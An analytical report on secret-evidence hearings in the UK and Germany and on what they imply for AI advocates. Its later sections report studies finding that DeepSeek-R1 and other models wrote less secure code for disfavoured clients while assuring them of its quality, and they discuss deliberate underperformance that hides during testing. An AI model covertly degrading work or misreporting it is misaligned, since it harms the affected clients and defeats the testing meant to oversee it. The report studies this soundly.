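The government responded to Ouseley's report six weeks later. It may have been about to respond anyway, because a minister had already promised a response by early 2024 and McCullough understood that officials had done much of the work. The government accepted most of the recommendations and promised two databases and a support office in Belfast.

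### The search of Rachel Toney's safe

The United States has held Abu Faraj al-Libi at Guantanamo Bay for nearly 20 years. Before that, he says, the CIA held and tortured him in secret prisons. He is suing the British government, alleging that its intelligence agencies, MI5 and MI6, sent questions for his interrogators to ask when the agencies knew, or should have known, how he was being treated. He nominated two special advocates, Tim Buley and Rachel Toney.

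Toney had also been a special advocate for Abu Zubaydah, another Guantanamo prisoner who had made similar allegations. The government settled his claim in July 2025. She kept the secret files from that case in a safe at her chambers, the offices that barristers share. As the safe filled up, she twice asked the support office to take some of the files away. In August, an MI6 caseworker asked for their return and added that nobody should keep them for use in another case, but they went uncollected for months.

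Al-Libi's lawyers wanted the agencies to search more widely for relevant documents. Toney knew what searches the agencies had already made for Zubaydah's case, and she relied on that knowledge at hearings in November and December. The government's barristers discussed the earlier case with her in detail and did not object. On 16 December Chamberlain, who was hearing the claim, ruled in her favour on how wide the searches should be.

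By then MI6 was pressing harder. On 2 December another MI6 caseworker wrote that one of the special advocates was working on a second case and should not have access to the Zubaydah material. In January the support office asked Toney for the files. She proposed keeping them until the next hearing, on 23 February, and said she might ask the judge to decide if the government disagreed.

An MI6 lawyer replied on 19 January that the agency's trust in her had suffered, and raised the possibility of reporting her to her vetting officer or her professional regulator. The next day an MI5 lawyer suggested writing to the Attorney General, who appoints special advocates.

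At 2.08 pm on 20 January 2026, a security officer from the Government Legal Department emailed Toney to say that staff would collect the files that day. She replied at 2.31 that she was out and that they would need her help to find the right papers. She also said she did not agree to them removing any notes that she or other special advocates had written, and asked them to come later in the week. The officer had already set off and could not read his work email on his phone.

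Three people arrived some time after three o'clock: a departmental security officer, a member of the support office, and a member of the team representing the government against al-Libi. A member of the chambers' staff let them into the safe, where they picked out the Zubaydah files by the labels on the spines. They also took papers that Toney held for a court that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, but put them back when they realised what they were. Then they opened her secure laptop, removed the Zubaydah folder and deleted it twice.

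The staff sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags, and none of the government's lawyers read them. Three days later Toney went to the department to look at her own notes, but could do so only with security officers watching. Before she arrived, one of the officers said she might have been prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act if she had refused to hand over the material.

On 6 February the government agreed to an order returning everything to her safe. The head of the government's lawyers later apologised to her for "a collective failure". The government's barrister confirmed only at a hearing on 25 March, after a pointed question from the judge, that the government was not accusing her of any impropriety.

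### Chamberlain's findings

Al-Libi's lawyers and both special advocates believed the agencies had wanted to weaken an advocate who was winning. His solicitors, Bhatt Murphy, made the allegation public in *High Court in Guantanamo detainee's torture claim considers MI6, MI5 and GCHQ* (2026). In his judgment of 19 June, Chamberlain declined to find that MI6 had an improper purpose. Its staff thought Toney was using the files in a way the rules did not permit, and he accepted that it had general national security reasons to object. He also held that the entry was lawful, because her chambers had let the staff in and the staff had not seen her refusal.

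He largely agreed with the government on the underlying rule. A special advocate who wants to use secret papers from one case in another needs the consent of whoever supplied them, or the court's permission. He would certainly have given Toney permission if anyone had raised the point, and she had suggested asking him.

But Chamberlain also found that the agencies' urgency in December and January came directly from Toney's use of the files in al-Libi's case. The security reasons he accepted are in secret evidence, so al-Libi cannot check them. Officials who sincerely regard an advocate's best material as a security problem can do the same damage as officials who want the advocate to lose. An honest motive would not have helped al-Libi much if Toney had gone into the February hearing without her notes.

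Chamberlain listed five failings. Officials had treated Toney as a suspect without any basis, and the talk of reporting her suggested to him that they did not understand the role of special advocates. Security staff had also claimed that the department owned anything a special advocate wrote from secret material and could take it back at any time. He thought legal ownership mattered less than the terms on which advocates hold their papers. The government probably owns the laptops, but that does not entitle the opposing side's colleagues to an advocate's notes.

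His third criticism was that the collection blurred the line between the support office and the rest of the department. He saw no good reason to go that afternoon, while Toney was away, and called it "glaringly inappropriate" that someone from the opposing team took part. The support office should have resisted, he found. Nobody had thought enough about the confidentiality of her notes and of messages from al-Libi's ordinary lawyers. It would be grossly unfair, he wrote, if the other side could even see such notes. Nobody had considered that her safe might also contain papers from other cases.

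The barrier around the support office failed, but the special advocate noticed and told the court, so the episode bears out half of what Lord Mance expected in *Tariq*. She and Buley described the incident as unprecedented, and Chamberlain thought the support office's staff had generally acted with robust independence in the past. This suggests the arrangement had mostly worked for about twenty years, although a less obvious breach might have gone unnoticed. It broke down in a case where the advocate was doing well and the agencies wanted something quickly.

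Chamberlain concluded that an excluded party's right to choose its advocate is necessary but not sufficient for confidence in the system. Al-Libi had chosen Toney, who was experienced, effective and loyal to his interests, but this did not protect her files.

The government promised new guidance on handling such material. Officials were to draft it within 21 days of the judgment, then allow 28 days for comments, including from special advocates and the intelligence agencies. Chamberlain said that, at a minimum, the guidance should allow only people working for the support office to collect an advocate's papers, and should require them to store or destroy confidential notes without ever giving the other side access. He put off deciding whether the court should do more until he had seen the guidance. The timetable suggested publication in late summer, but the government does not appear to have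 published any guidance by early December 2026.

### The ban on Palestine Action

Governments also use secret evidence to defend bans on organisations. In July 2025 the Home Secretary used a terrorism law to ban Palestine Action, a protest group known for damaging the property of defence companies. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it became a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, challenged the ban. In February 2026 the High Court ruled that it unlawfully interfered with the right to protest, according to Garden Court Chambers (2026), where some of her lawyers work.

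In June, five Court of Appeal judges reversed that ruling in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). By then more than 700 criminal cases connected with the group were awaiting trial. The judges acknowledged that the ban might deter people from supporting the Palestinian cause at all, but thought the group's escalating campaign of serious damage outweighed this. They gave weight to the Home Secretary's assessment of the threat. They also refused Ammori permission to argue on appeal that the group should have had a chance to make its case before it was banned.

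The Court of Appeal wrote a second, secret judgment about the secret evidence, so neither Ammori nor the public can tell how much that evidence mattered. The ban is narrower than the exclusion of a whole value system, because it was a response to what the group did, and people who share the group's views may still campaign for them in other ways. The decision still binds the group's supporters, though they can read only part of it.

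One of Ammori's three special advocates was Buley. Another was Jesse Nicholls, who represented al-Libi in the open part of his case. The same few lawyers appear in case after case, so a threat to report one of them could easily make the others more cautious.

Ammori then appealed again. The UK Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether the ban is compatible with free speech and freedom of assembly, according to the case summary for *R (on the application of Ammori) v Secretary of State* (2026). The justices heard the case on 4 and 5 November and closed the last afternoon to the public. They had apparently not given judgment by early December.

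### Control of an AI advocate's files and machines

An AI advocate would also produce working papers, such as drafts, search histories, records of its conversations with the community and the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the excluding party ran the advocate on its own servers, that party would hold all of these from the start, without having to send anyone to a safe.

Toney got her files back within three weeks because she knew they were missing and could complain to a judge. An AI advocate might be unable to do either. Somebody could copy its notes without changing them, and if somebody deleted them, a restarted model would not remember that they had existed. The community would therefore need a log of everyone who opened, copied or altered the files, kept by somebody outside the excluding party's control.

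Running the advocate on the community's own hardware would protect the notes, but the excluding party would be unlikely to send its secret evidence there. A possible compromise is to follow the British division between ordinary lawyers and special advocates. One copy of the advocate could work with the community on the community's machines, while another read the secret evidence on machines run by a neutral body. The excluding party could ask that body to remove dangerous material but could not remove it itself. Unlike the Special Advocates' Support Office, the neutral body would need staff who did not work for the excluding party and a budget that the excluding party could not cut.

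Using a separate copy would also remove much of the reason for a taint check. The neutral body could start a fresh copy for each case and erase it afterwards, so the copy would have no earlier secrets to reveal. But Toney succeeded because she had worked on an earlier case and kept her notes. Government lawyers carry their experience from one case to the next, and an excluding party's AI could do the same. If the community's advocate started fresh each time, it would lack the kind of knowledge Toney used to win al-Libi a wider search. The neutral body could make up for some of this by keeping the secret rulings and records from earlier cases and giving each new advocate access to them.

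## Germany's case against the NPD and the state's informants

Al-Libi's case went on after the British government gave Toney's files back, but in 2003 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stopped the case against the NPD because the state had informants among the leaders of the party it wanted to ban. The judges disagreed about whether the informants' presence was enough to make the hearing unfair, or whether someone had to show that the informants had damaged the defence. An AI advocate built on a model owned by the side seeking exclusion raises the same question.

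### How Germany bans a party

The German constitution allows a ban on any party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". The drafters included this provision because they had seen the Nazis destroy a democracy from within. Three bodies can apply for a ban: the federal government, the Bundestag (the elected parliament) and the Bundesrat (the chamber that represents the state governments). Only the Constitutional Court can impose one. If it does, it dissolves the party, forbids any substitute and can confiscate the party's assets. It has banned two parties, a successor to the Nazi Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

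A party-ban case is unusually close to excluding a value system by formal hearing. The applicants are the side seeking exclusion, the accused party is the challenged community, and the court is the decision-maker. The court has also defined the values a party may not attack: human dignity, equal participation in democracy, and the rule of law. A party can campaign for a constitutional monarchy, or for replacing parliament with referendums, without risking a ban, but it cannot work to give some citizens a lower legal status because of their ancestry.

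A party ban is still narrower than the exclusion of a whole creed. It is "not a means for prohibiting views or an ideology", according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017). The court can dissolve a party only if the party works actively and systematically towards its aims, and people who share its views keep their votes afterwards.

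### Informants among the party's leaders

The National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD) is a far-right party founded in 1964. It won only 0.4 percent of the vote in the 2002 federal election, but its membership had doubled to about 6,500 in the five years to 2001. In early 2001 all three bodies applied to ban it, calling it racist, anti-Semitic and close to National Socialism.

Germany has a federal domestic intelligence office and one for each of its 16 states. These offices recruit party members as informants and usually pay them. In January 2002, three months after deciding to hold a hearing, the court learned that one NPD official was an informant for a state office. The applications had cited his statements several times. The applicants then admitted there were other informants, some in the party's leadership.

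The NPD asked the court to end the case, arguing that the informants had given the state access to its legal strategy. The applicants denied spying on the strategy. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* (2003) reports that informants made up less than 15 percent of the party's leaders on each of three dates the court examined. Each state's leadership included one or two on average. An intelligence office stayed in contact with an informant in the national leadership long after all three applications had been filed, and officials tried to recruit another national leader during the case.

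German law requires a two-thirds majority of the court's eight-member panel, or six votes, for any decision that disadvantages a party in a ban case. Refusing to end the case counted as such a decision because it would have put the NPD through a hearing. Seven justices voted, four to continue and three to stop, so the case ended. Two votes to stop would have been enough. The ruling was procedural, so neither side's reasoning bound later courts, and the applicants were free to try again without new facts.

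### Three justices against four

Justices Hassemer, Broß and Osterloh thought that the informants' presence had spoiled the case. They reasoned that a leader who owes loyalty to both the party and the state will inevitably influence the party's decisions, and that a party with such leaders cannot defend itself freely, whether or not the applicants have learned its strategy. The applications also relied heavily on statements by current or former informants without disclosing who they were. The three justices accepted that an exceptional danger might justify continuing a case despite such faults, but the applicants had not claimed one.

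Justices Sommer, Jentsch, Di Fabio and Mellinghoff wanted proof of harm. They saw no sign that the state had steered the NPD so heavily that its politics were no longer its own. If it had, the NPD would no longer have been a party in the legal sense, and the application would have failed for that reason. They thought the court should deal with tainted statements by hearing the evidence in public and working out which statements really belonged to the party. They would have considered the proceedings unfair to the defence only if the court could establish that the state had spied on the party's strategy in a way that made an adequate defence impossible. A risk or even a likelihood of spying was not enough. They added that the state's duty to protect people from violence continues while a case is running.

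The four judges read the known facts reasonably, since nobody had shown that any strategy had leaked, and a small minority of leaders could hardly have invented the party's racism. But their test was very hard for the NPD to meet. The party did not know who all the informants were, so it could not say what they had passed on, and the people who did know worked for the other side. The three judges avoided this problem but ended a case that might have been sound.

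### The rules of 2017

The Bundesrat applied again in December 2013, this time alone. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), the court turned the minority's view into a requirement. It reasoned that outsiders usually cannot trace how much influence an informant has had, so that influence should not decide the case. The state must therefore drop its informants on the party's national and state executive committees, and on those of its sub-organisations, no later than when it announces its plan to apply. It may not stay in touch with them afterwards under the pretext of looking after them. The rule does not cover convention delegates, members of parliament or their staff, because they have less say in how the party presents itself.

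The applicant must also show that its evidence does not come from informants. If doubts remain after the court investigates, the court may not use that evidence, but the case can continue on the rest.

On spying on legal strategy, the court's position was closer to that of the four justices in 2003. The state may keep watching a party during the case, but it violates the party's right to a fair trial if it deliberately spies on the party's legal strategy and so makes a proper defence impossible or much harder. It also violates that right if it picks up information about the strategy by accident and uses it against the party. The applicant seeking the ban must explain what it has done to prevent this. The court can continue the case despite a serious breach of these rules if the danger from the party clearly outweighs the unfairness.

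The court relied largely on the word of interior ministers and other officials that no informants had remained in the party's leadership since 6 December 2012 at the latest, eight days before the Bundesrat voted to apply for a ban. In 2015 the court asked for more proof and received files with some passages blacked out. The NPD objected to the redactions, but the court accepted that they protected people's lives and the agencies' methods.

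The court gave two reasons for believing the ministers. The first was that they were not themselves the applicant. This is rather weak, because the applicant, the Bundesrat, represents the governments to which the state ministers belonged. The second was that a minister who lied would risk their career and the collapse of the case. This is more convincing, because any informant or official who knew the truth could have exposed the lie.

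The applicant also produced instructions telling the agencies not to collect information about the NPD's strategy. The party replied that police had watched two of its regional leaders in the summer of 2015. The police had in fact been following a man they considered dangerous, and the two leaders had picked him up when he was released from custody.

The NPD chose its own lawyers but said it could not pay them, because the Bundestag's president was deducting a debt from its public funding. The court refused to order the payments and pointed the party to the administrative courts and to legal aid.

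### Saved by its own weakness

The justices then unanimously rejected the ban. They found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans, that this aim violated human dignity, and that the party was working towards it systematically. But they saw no real possibility that the party would succeed. It had fewer than 6,000 members, no seats in any state parliament, and no other party willing to work with it. The court thus abandoned the rule it had applied when it banned the Communists in 1956, that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success.

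At the hearing, the NPD's chairman had told the court that membership had grown by 8 percent in a year. Political leaders want to look strong, even when their best defence is that their party is weak. A good advocate for a small and widely hated community might have to make an argument that its client finds humiliating, and an advocate that left out that argument could say it was respecting the client's pride.

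### The AfD and the informants nobody discusses

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) is a much larger right-wing party, and politicians have argued for years about whether to apply for a ban. The federal intelligence office has classed it as a suspected extremist group since 2021. Ogorek (2025) explains in *Rechtswissenschaftliche Untersuchung der Bedeutung des Gutachtens des Bundesamtes für Verfassungsschutz* that the law allows the office to use informants against such groups. One purpose of the monitoring is to prepare for a possible ban, but using informants to build the case can also cause it to fail.

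In May 2025 the office raised its classification of the AfD to confirmed extremist. A Cologne court largely granted the party's urgent application against the new classification in February 2026, and the main hearing will begin on 10 March 2027, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported in December. The office still monitors the AfD as a suspected case, according to the broadcaster DW.

The informant question has been a minor part of the debate. A motion for a ban in the previous Bundestag, whose term ended in early 2025, called on the federal and state governments to establish strict freedom from state influence immediately and to confirm to parliament when they had done so. The Bundestag never applied for a ban. The agencies do not appear to have said publicly whether they have informants in the AfD's leadership or have withdrawn any.

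Later contributions have mostly been about issues other than the informants. In September 2026, Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, cited the NPD's case as a warning that proceedings could last years and still fail, according to Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*. *Stellungnahme des RAV im schriftlichen Anhörungsverfahren* (Jung, 2026), written for a lawyers' association, calls the fear of failing at the first stage unfounded and does not mention informants in that discussion. But the first NPD case had already passed that stage when the informant came to light.

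Jung also recommends using evidence that campaigners have collected from public sources. The Schwarzwälder Bote's *Warum ein AFD-Verbotsverfahren trotz neuem Gutachten umstritten ist* (2026) describes a similar approach by a group of experts, whose report drew on the AfD's programmes, parliamentary motions and officials' statements. Using public sources removes only part of the risk, because the court might have to disregard a public speech if the official who gave it turned out to be an informant.

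No application is imminent. Knauth's *Hamburg: IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026) reports that the federal and state interior ministers ended a conference on 4 December 2026 without agreeing on any next steps. The AfD's co-leader, Alice Weidel, expects an application in 2027, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *„Sie werden es probieren“* (2026). By then, one of the interior ministers could be from the AfD, which may be about to take power in Saxony-Anhalt. In 2017 the court relied on interior ministers to confirm that the informants had gone, and a minister from the accused party would have a reason not to help.

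### An advocate built on the opponent's model

If the 2017 rule for party leaders applied to AI advocates, a connection to the side seeking exclusion would disqualify an advocate even without proof that it had held back. The court's reasoning fits a model at least as well as a committee, because outsiders usually cannot trace a trainer's influence on a model either, although researchers are testing ways to detect divided loyalty. The NPD's other leaders could also outvote the informants, who were fewer than one in six, whereas a supplied advocate has no independent colleagues unless somebody provides them.

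An important difference is that the informants were secret, while a community would usually know who had built its advocate and could look for faults. The excluding party could also cut some of its ties by handing over the weights, no longer updating the model and keeping no record of its conversations, much as the German agencies had to drop their informants and avoid further contact. But this would end only its access to the advocate. The court was willing to treat a former informant's statements as the NPD's own once enough time had passed, whereas a loyalty trained into a model does not fade when contact ends.

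The best argument for requiring proof of harm is that disqualification may leave the community worse off. When the agencies withdrew their informants, the NPD still had its leaders and lawyers. A community that gave up every model connected to its opponent might have to rely on a much weaker one. Developers also sometimes train models on the output of other models, so a strict rule would need to specify how close a connection must be to count, as the German court did when it limited its rule to executive committees.

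It matters who bears the consequences of a breach. In 2003 only the state did, because it lost its case against the NPD. Similarly, if an advocate's connection to the excluding party disqualified it, the exclusion hearing should stop until the community had another advocate of comparable ability. The excluding party would then have a reason to help provide one. A community might try to exploit this rule by choosing its opponent's model and complaining later. To prevent that, the decision-maker could disqualify a model for the connection alone if the excluding party had imposed it, but require the community to show harm if it had chosen the model freely, knowing where it came from and having a real alternative.

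The excluding party should have to prove that it had cut its ties, as the Bundesrat did, but its signed statement would be less reliable than a German minister's. The ministers could expect to lose office if they lied, whereas a coalition that expected to hold power permanently after the ruling would have much less to fear from exposure. The decision-maker would therefore need evidence that the coalition did not control.

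Copying the exception for dangerous parties would also be risky. An excluding party will nearly always say that the community it wants to exclude is dangerous, and a decision-maker who agreed could let a tainted hearing continue to a permanent ruling. Some communities would be dangerous, as the four justices of 2003 insisted, but the police can act against violence while a hearing is on hold. In 2017 the court said that police powers and criminal law were the right response to the NPD's threats and intimidation.

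## DeepSeek-R1's weaker code for groups its government disfavours

The judges in the NPD case could only reason about how informants had affected the party, because nobody could rerun its history without them. With a language model, a paired test allows such a comparison. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike ran one on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and found that it wrote less secure software for several groups the Chinese government treats as hostile. The test involved programming rather than advocacy, but the developer had released the model for general use, and nobody had built the fault in for an experiment.

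### Fifty tasks and 121 wordings

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own servers could not have affected the results. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. Each task came with a one-line instruction to generate code, which could also name a client, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 wordings of that line and ran every task five times with each, for 250 answers per wording and 30,250 in total. The client was irrelevant to the task, so an unbiased model should have done equally well for every client.

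When no client was named, 19 percent of R1's answers contained code with flaws that an attacker could exploit. That rose to 27.2 percent when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent. Mentioning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a summary of the first reports that September, reports nearly twice as many flaws for certain groups, a larger gap than CrowdStrike later published.

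In one example, the researchers asked for code to handle PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure program when they named no client. When they said the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code, read users' data by an unsafe method and produced a program that wasn't valid code. The accompanying text described the code as following "PayPal's best practices".

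In a second example, CrowdStrike used a longer prompt with many sensitive terms to ask for a website for Uyghurs. The site worked and looked finished, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read the members' details. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

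R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It often drafted a detailed plan for the task in its written reasoning, then replied only that it could not help.

### How many answers a paired test needs

Chance alone will produce some difference between two sets of answers. Testers usually want no more than a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and at least an 80 percent chance of catching a real gap. For two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the standard estimate of the number of independent answers needed for each client is:

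n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With rates of 19 and 27.2 percent, the term in square brackets is 0.352 and the squared gap is 0.0067, which gives about 410 answers per client. Smaller gaps take many more answers to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

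| Failure rate for the neutral client | Failure rate for the tested client | Answers needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 23% | about 1,620 |
| 19% | 27.2% | about 410 |
| 19% | 38% | about 85 |

CrowdStrike had 250 answers per wording, which gives slightly less than a 60 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the Tibet one. Those answers were not fully independent, since five attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. Using the same 50 tasks for every client partly offsets this, because task difficulty then affects every client's results in much the same way.

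A bigger problem is the number of comparisons. If none of the 120 wordings had any effect, about six would still pass the 5 percent test by chance. If the answers are treated as independent, a gap like the one for Tibet would appear by chance about 3 percent of the time, which is weak evidence for one result picked from 120. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because the significant results included several groups that Beijing is known to disfavour. A strict correction for 120 comparisons would raise the requirement to about 1,000 answers per wording. A challenged community would not need this correction if it tested its advocate only for its own group and said so in advance.

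### A failed replication and tests of later models

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it gains from news of a hidden danger in AI tools. It also used another language model to grade the code. A human checked 85 of the grades, and the model had identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 percent of them. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real gap, but a grader that reacted to the words "Falun Gong" in a program could create a false one. CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid the clients' names from the grader.

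An attempt to repeat the study found no noticeable difference between sensitive and neutral wordings. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes running 20 tasks five times each with two of the sensitive wordings and a neutral one. That gave 100 answers per wording, enough to detect a gap of the size CrowdStrike reported only about 28 percent of the time. The grader also marked about 85 percent of the neutral answers as vulnerable, which left little room for the others to be worse. Static analysis of 282 samples, in which a program scans code for known mistakes without running it, also found no noticeable difference. According to the post, the team had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

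The neutral rates of 19 and 85 percent are for the same model, so they must depend heavily on the tasks and the grading. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026), all eight models tested wrote vulnerable code more than 56 percent of the time. So a developer's claim that its advocate fails on only a fifth of tasks would mean little without a comparison on the same tasks with the same grader.

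In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested a later DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, along with three other Chinese models and the American Claude Opus 4.6. In its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the four Chinese models, including V4-Pro, wrote more vulnerable code when told that the client was the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase in vulnerability, 130 percent on the firm's scoring system. V4-Pro's increase was at most 20 percent, and Claude's code became more secure. The firm had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose.

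V4-Pro still refused some work for Falun Gong. In one run that Booz Allen reproduces, its reasoning included China's ban on the movement and ended with the conclusion that it would be better to decline. Refusals were so common across the study that the firm could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. That weakens the comparison, because the tasks a model accepts from one client may be easier than those it accepts from another. Booz Allen also claims in its technical appendix that the Chinese models refused every China-related task in one set, yet its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80 percent. The firm has invested in tools for evaluating foreign models, and it wants Washington to keep Chinese ones out of government work.

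Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports a cleaner test by Hirundo that used working attacks instead of a grader's opinion. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service for storing users' secrets 190 times for each client. At least one attack succeeded against 70 percent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. According to Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, almost 47 percent of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's secrets, versus about 37 percent for neutral clients. Asking explicitly for secure code did not close the American contractor's gap.

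Hirundo also ran a static scanner over 1,840 apps. With the rules it used, the scanner flagged two, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144. The static analysis in the failed replication could also have missed a real difference.

Hirundo, which sells repairs for models like this one, says the gaps disappeared after it altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it picked because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. The paper reports finding no outside replication by 1 November, although Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the original conclusions.

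The evidence about R1 itself consists of one suggestive study and one attempt to repeat it that was too small to confirm or refute it. The broader claim that some released models do worse work for some clients has better support, because three companies found this using different methods, though all three had something to sell.

### Refusal, accident and intent

A client who is openly refused knows to ask again or look elsewhere, but one who receives a finished program with a hidden flaw has no reason to do either. If R1 randomly refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, five attempts would all fail only about 2 percent of the time. R1 probably refused some tasks more consistently than others, though, and a refusal just before a hearing could still be disastrous.

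Hidden flaws can arise unintentionally. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests another possible explanation, which it did not test. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to follow them may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, which could then have affected unrelated work. This would be a case of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow makes a model behave badly in other areas. Lawfare considers the concern justified for Chinese models.

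Deliberate underperformance would look much the same to the client. R1 gave assurances of quality with the faulty payment program, as a model hiding its lack of effort would, but it may well give similar assurances with its good code. Its written reasoning might help show whether the faults were deliberate. In one of Booz Allen's runs, another Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, then did the work anyway and produced unusually buggy code, but even that doesn't show whether it meant the code to be bad.

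The Uyghur website would expose its members to the same danger whether the fault was accidental or deliberate, but intent matters more for the remedy. A developer that learns of an accidental fault can try to train it out, and a paired test should keep finding the fault until the developer succeeds. A model that underperforms on purpose might do good work whenever it recognises a test, which is why researchers have trained models to underperform and then asked auditors to catch them.

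An excluding party would benefit from an accidental fault in its model. If it noticed that the model argued badly for the challenged community, it could leave the model alone, without having to order anything or hide any instructions. A rule that disqualified an advocate only for deliberate sabotage would miss this, so the decision-maker should act on the measured gap without waiting for proof of a motive.

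### Why a brief is harder to test than code

A company that uses a coding model daily for years will feel the effect of an 8-point gap and can collect hundreds of answers to measure it, but a community has only one hearing. Suppose the community thinks there is an even chance that its advocate has a fault like the one CrowdStrike reported, and then finds a serious flaw in the brief. A faulty advocate would produce such a flaw 27.2 percent of the time and a sound one 19 percent, so finding the flaw raises the chance that the advocate is faulty only from 50 to 59 percent. The community therefore has to run its paired test on practice cases beforehand, with the exact version that will argue the real case.

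Briefs are also harder to grade than code. Hirundo could attack an app and see whether it leaked, but there is no equivalent test for a brief. Expert readers will disagree about which of two briefs is more persuasive, and a human or AI grader who finds the community repugnant may mark down a good argument for it. A brief's worst fault may be an argument it leaves out.

There is also no obvious neutral client to use for comparison. Tibet was irrelevant to the PayPal program, so any difference in quality counted against the model. But a brief is about the community it represents, so if an examiner replaces a feared sect with a popular church, the facts and available arguments change too. The brief for the sect might be weaker because its case is weaker.

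An examiner could avoid much of this by using invented communities. Two case files could be identical except for the group's beliefs, with the same strong argument buried in both, such as an offer to give up the practice that caused the dispute. The examiner would then count how many briefs use the offer, which is nearly as easy to check as a leak. If the advocate used it in 90 percent of briefs for one group and 70 percent for the other, about 60 briefs for each would usually be enough to detect the gap. The method can detect only the omission of arguments that an examiner planted, and it is a poor test of whether the advocate can find an argument that no examiner has thought of.

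### What developers promise

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, a document it uses to train its Claude models, allows Claude to decline all or part of a task without always explaining why. But Claude must be open about declining and must not hand over a weaker result while pretending otherwise, which the constitution treats as a form of dishonesty. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere, even if the business deploying it would prefer silence.

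Under this rule, a model could openly refuse to help Falun Gong but could not secretly write bad code for it. The rule fits accidental faults less well, because a model that has absorbed a bad association isn't pretending and may not detect that its work for one group is worse.

Tests of even-handedness come closer to measuring the result. In November 2025 Anthropic published one that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the requests in each pair taking opposing political sides. It compared the depth and quality of the two answers, and also counted refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic's own model did the main grading, though the company checked the results with other graders, including GPT-5.

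A month earlier, OpenAI had published a different test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with political slants from left to right. It checked the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals and dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

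Both tests concentrated on American politics, where each side has millions of supporters and plenty of published arguments for a model to learn from. A small and widely hated community has neither, so a model could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still write weak briefs for a sect. The tests also didn't check whether naming an unpopular client worsens unrelated work, which is the fault CrowdStrike reported.

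A published rule gives a community a standard to hold the developer to and makes quiet sabotage harder to excuse if discovered, but it cannot show that the training worked. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, so a model trained specially for an exclusion hearing could fall outside a similar rule. The owner can also rewrite such a rule at any time. Before the hearing, a party that supplies an advocate for those it seeks to exclude should have to commit to a rule, an exact version of the model, and how large a gap in a paired test would disqualify the model.

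## AI debaters asked to argue against their own views

The best case for letting the side seeking exclusion supply the advocate comes from a training method called debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people checking them. Two copies of one model argue before a judge, and each earns a reward only by beating the other. If an advocate were trained this way, its developer's promise that it will not hold back would matter less.

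The side seeking exclusion could keep one copy of its model to argue for exclusion and give another to the community. The copies would have the same weights, so they should be equally capable, and neither would gain anything by helping the other. If equal ability and opposed rewards are enough, it hardly matters who built the model, and a rule like the German court's ban on informants in a party's leadership would be too strict for AI advocates.

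### Two copies and one reward

The game starts with a question, and each copy of the model states an answer. The copies then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks a winner. Training makes the winning moves more likely, and the copies play again. As one copy gets better at finding flaws, the other has to make arguments with fewer flaws.

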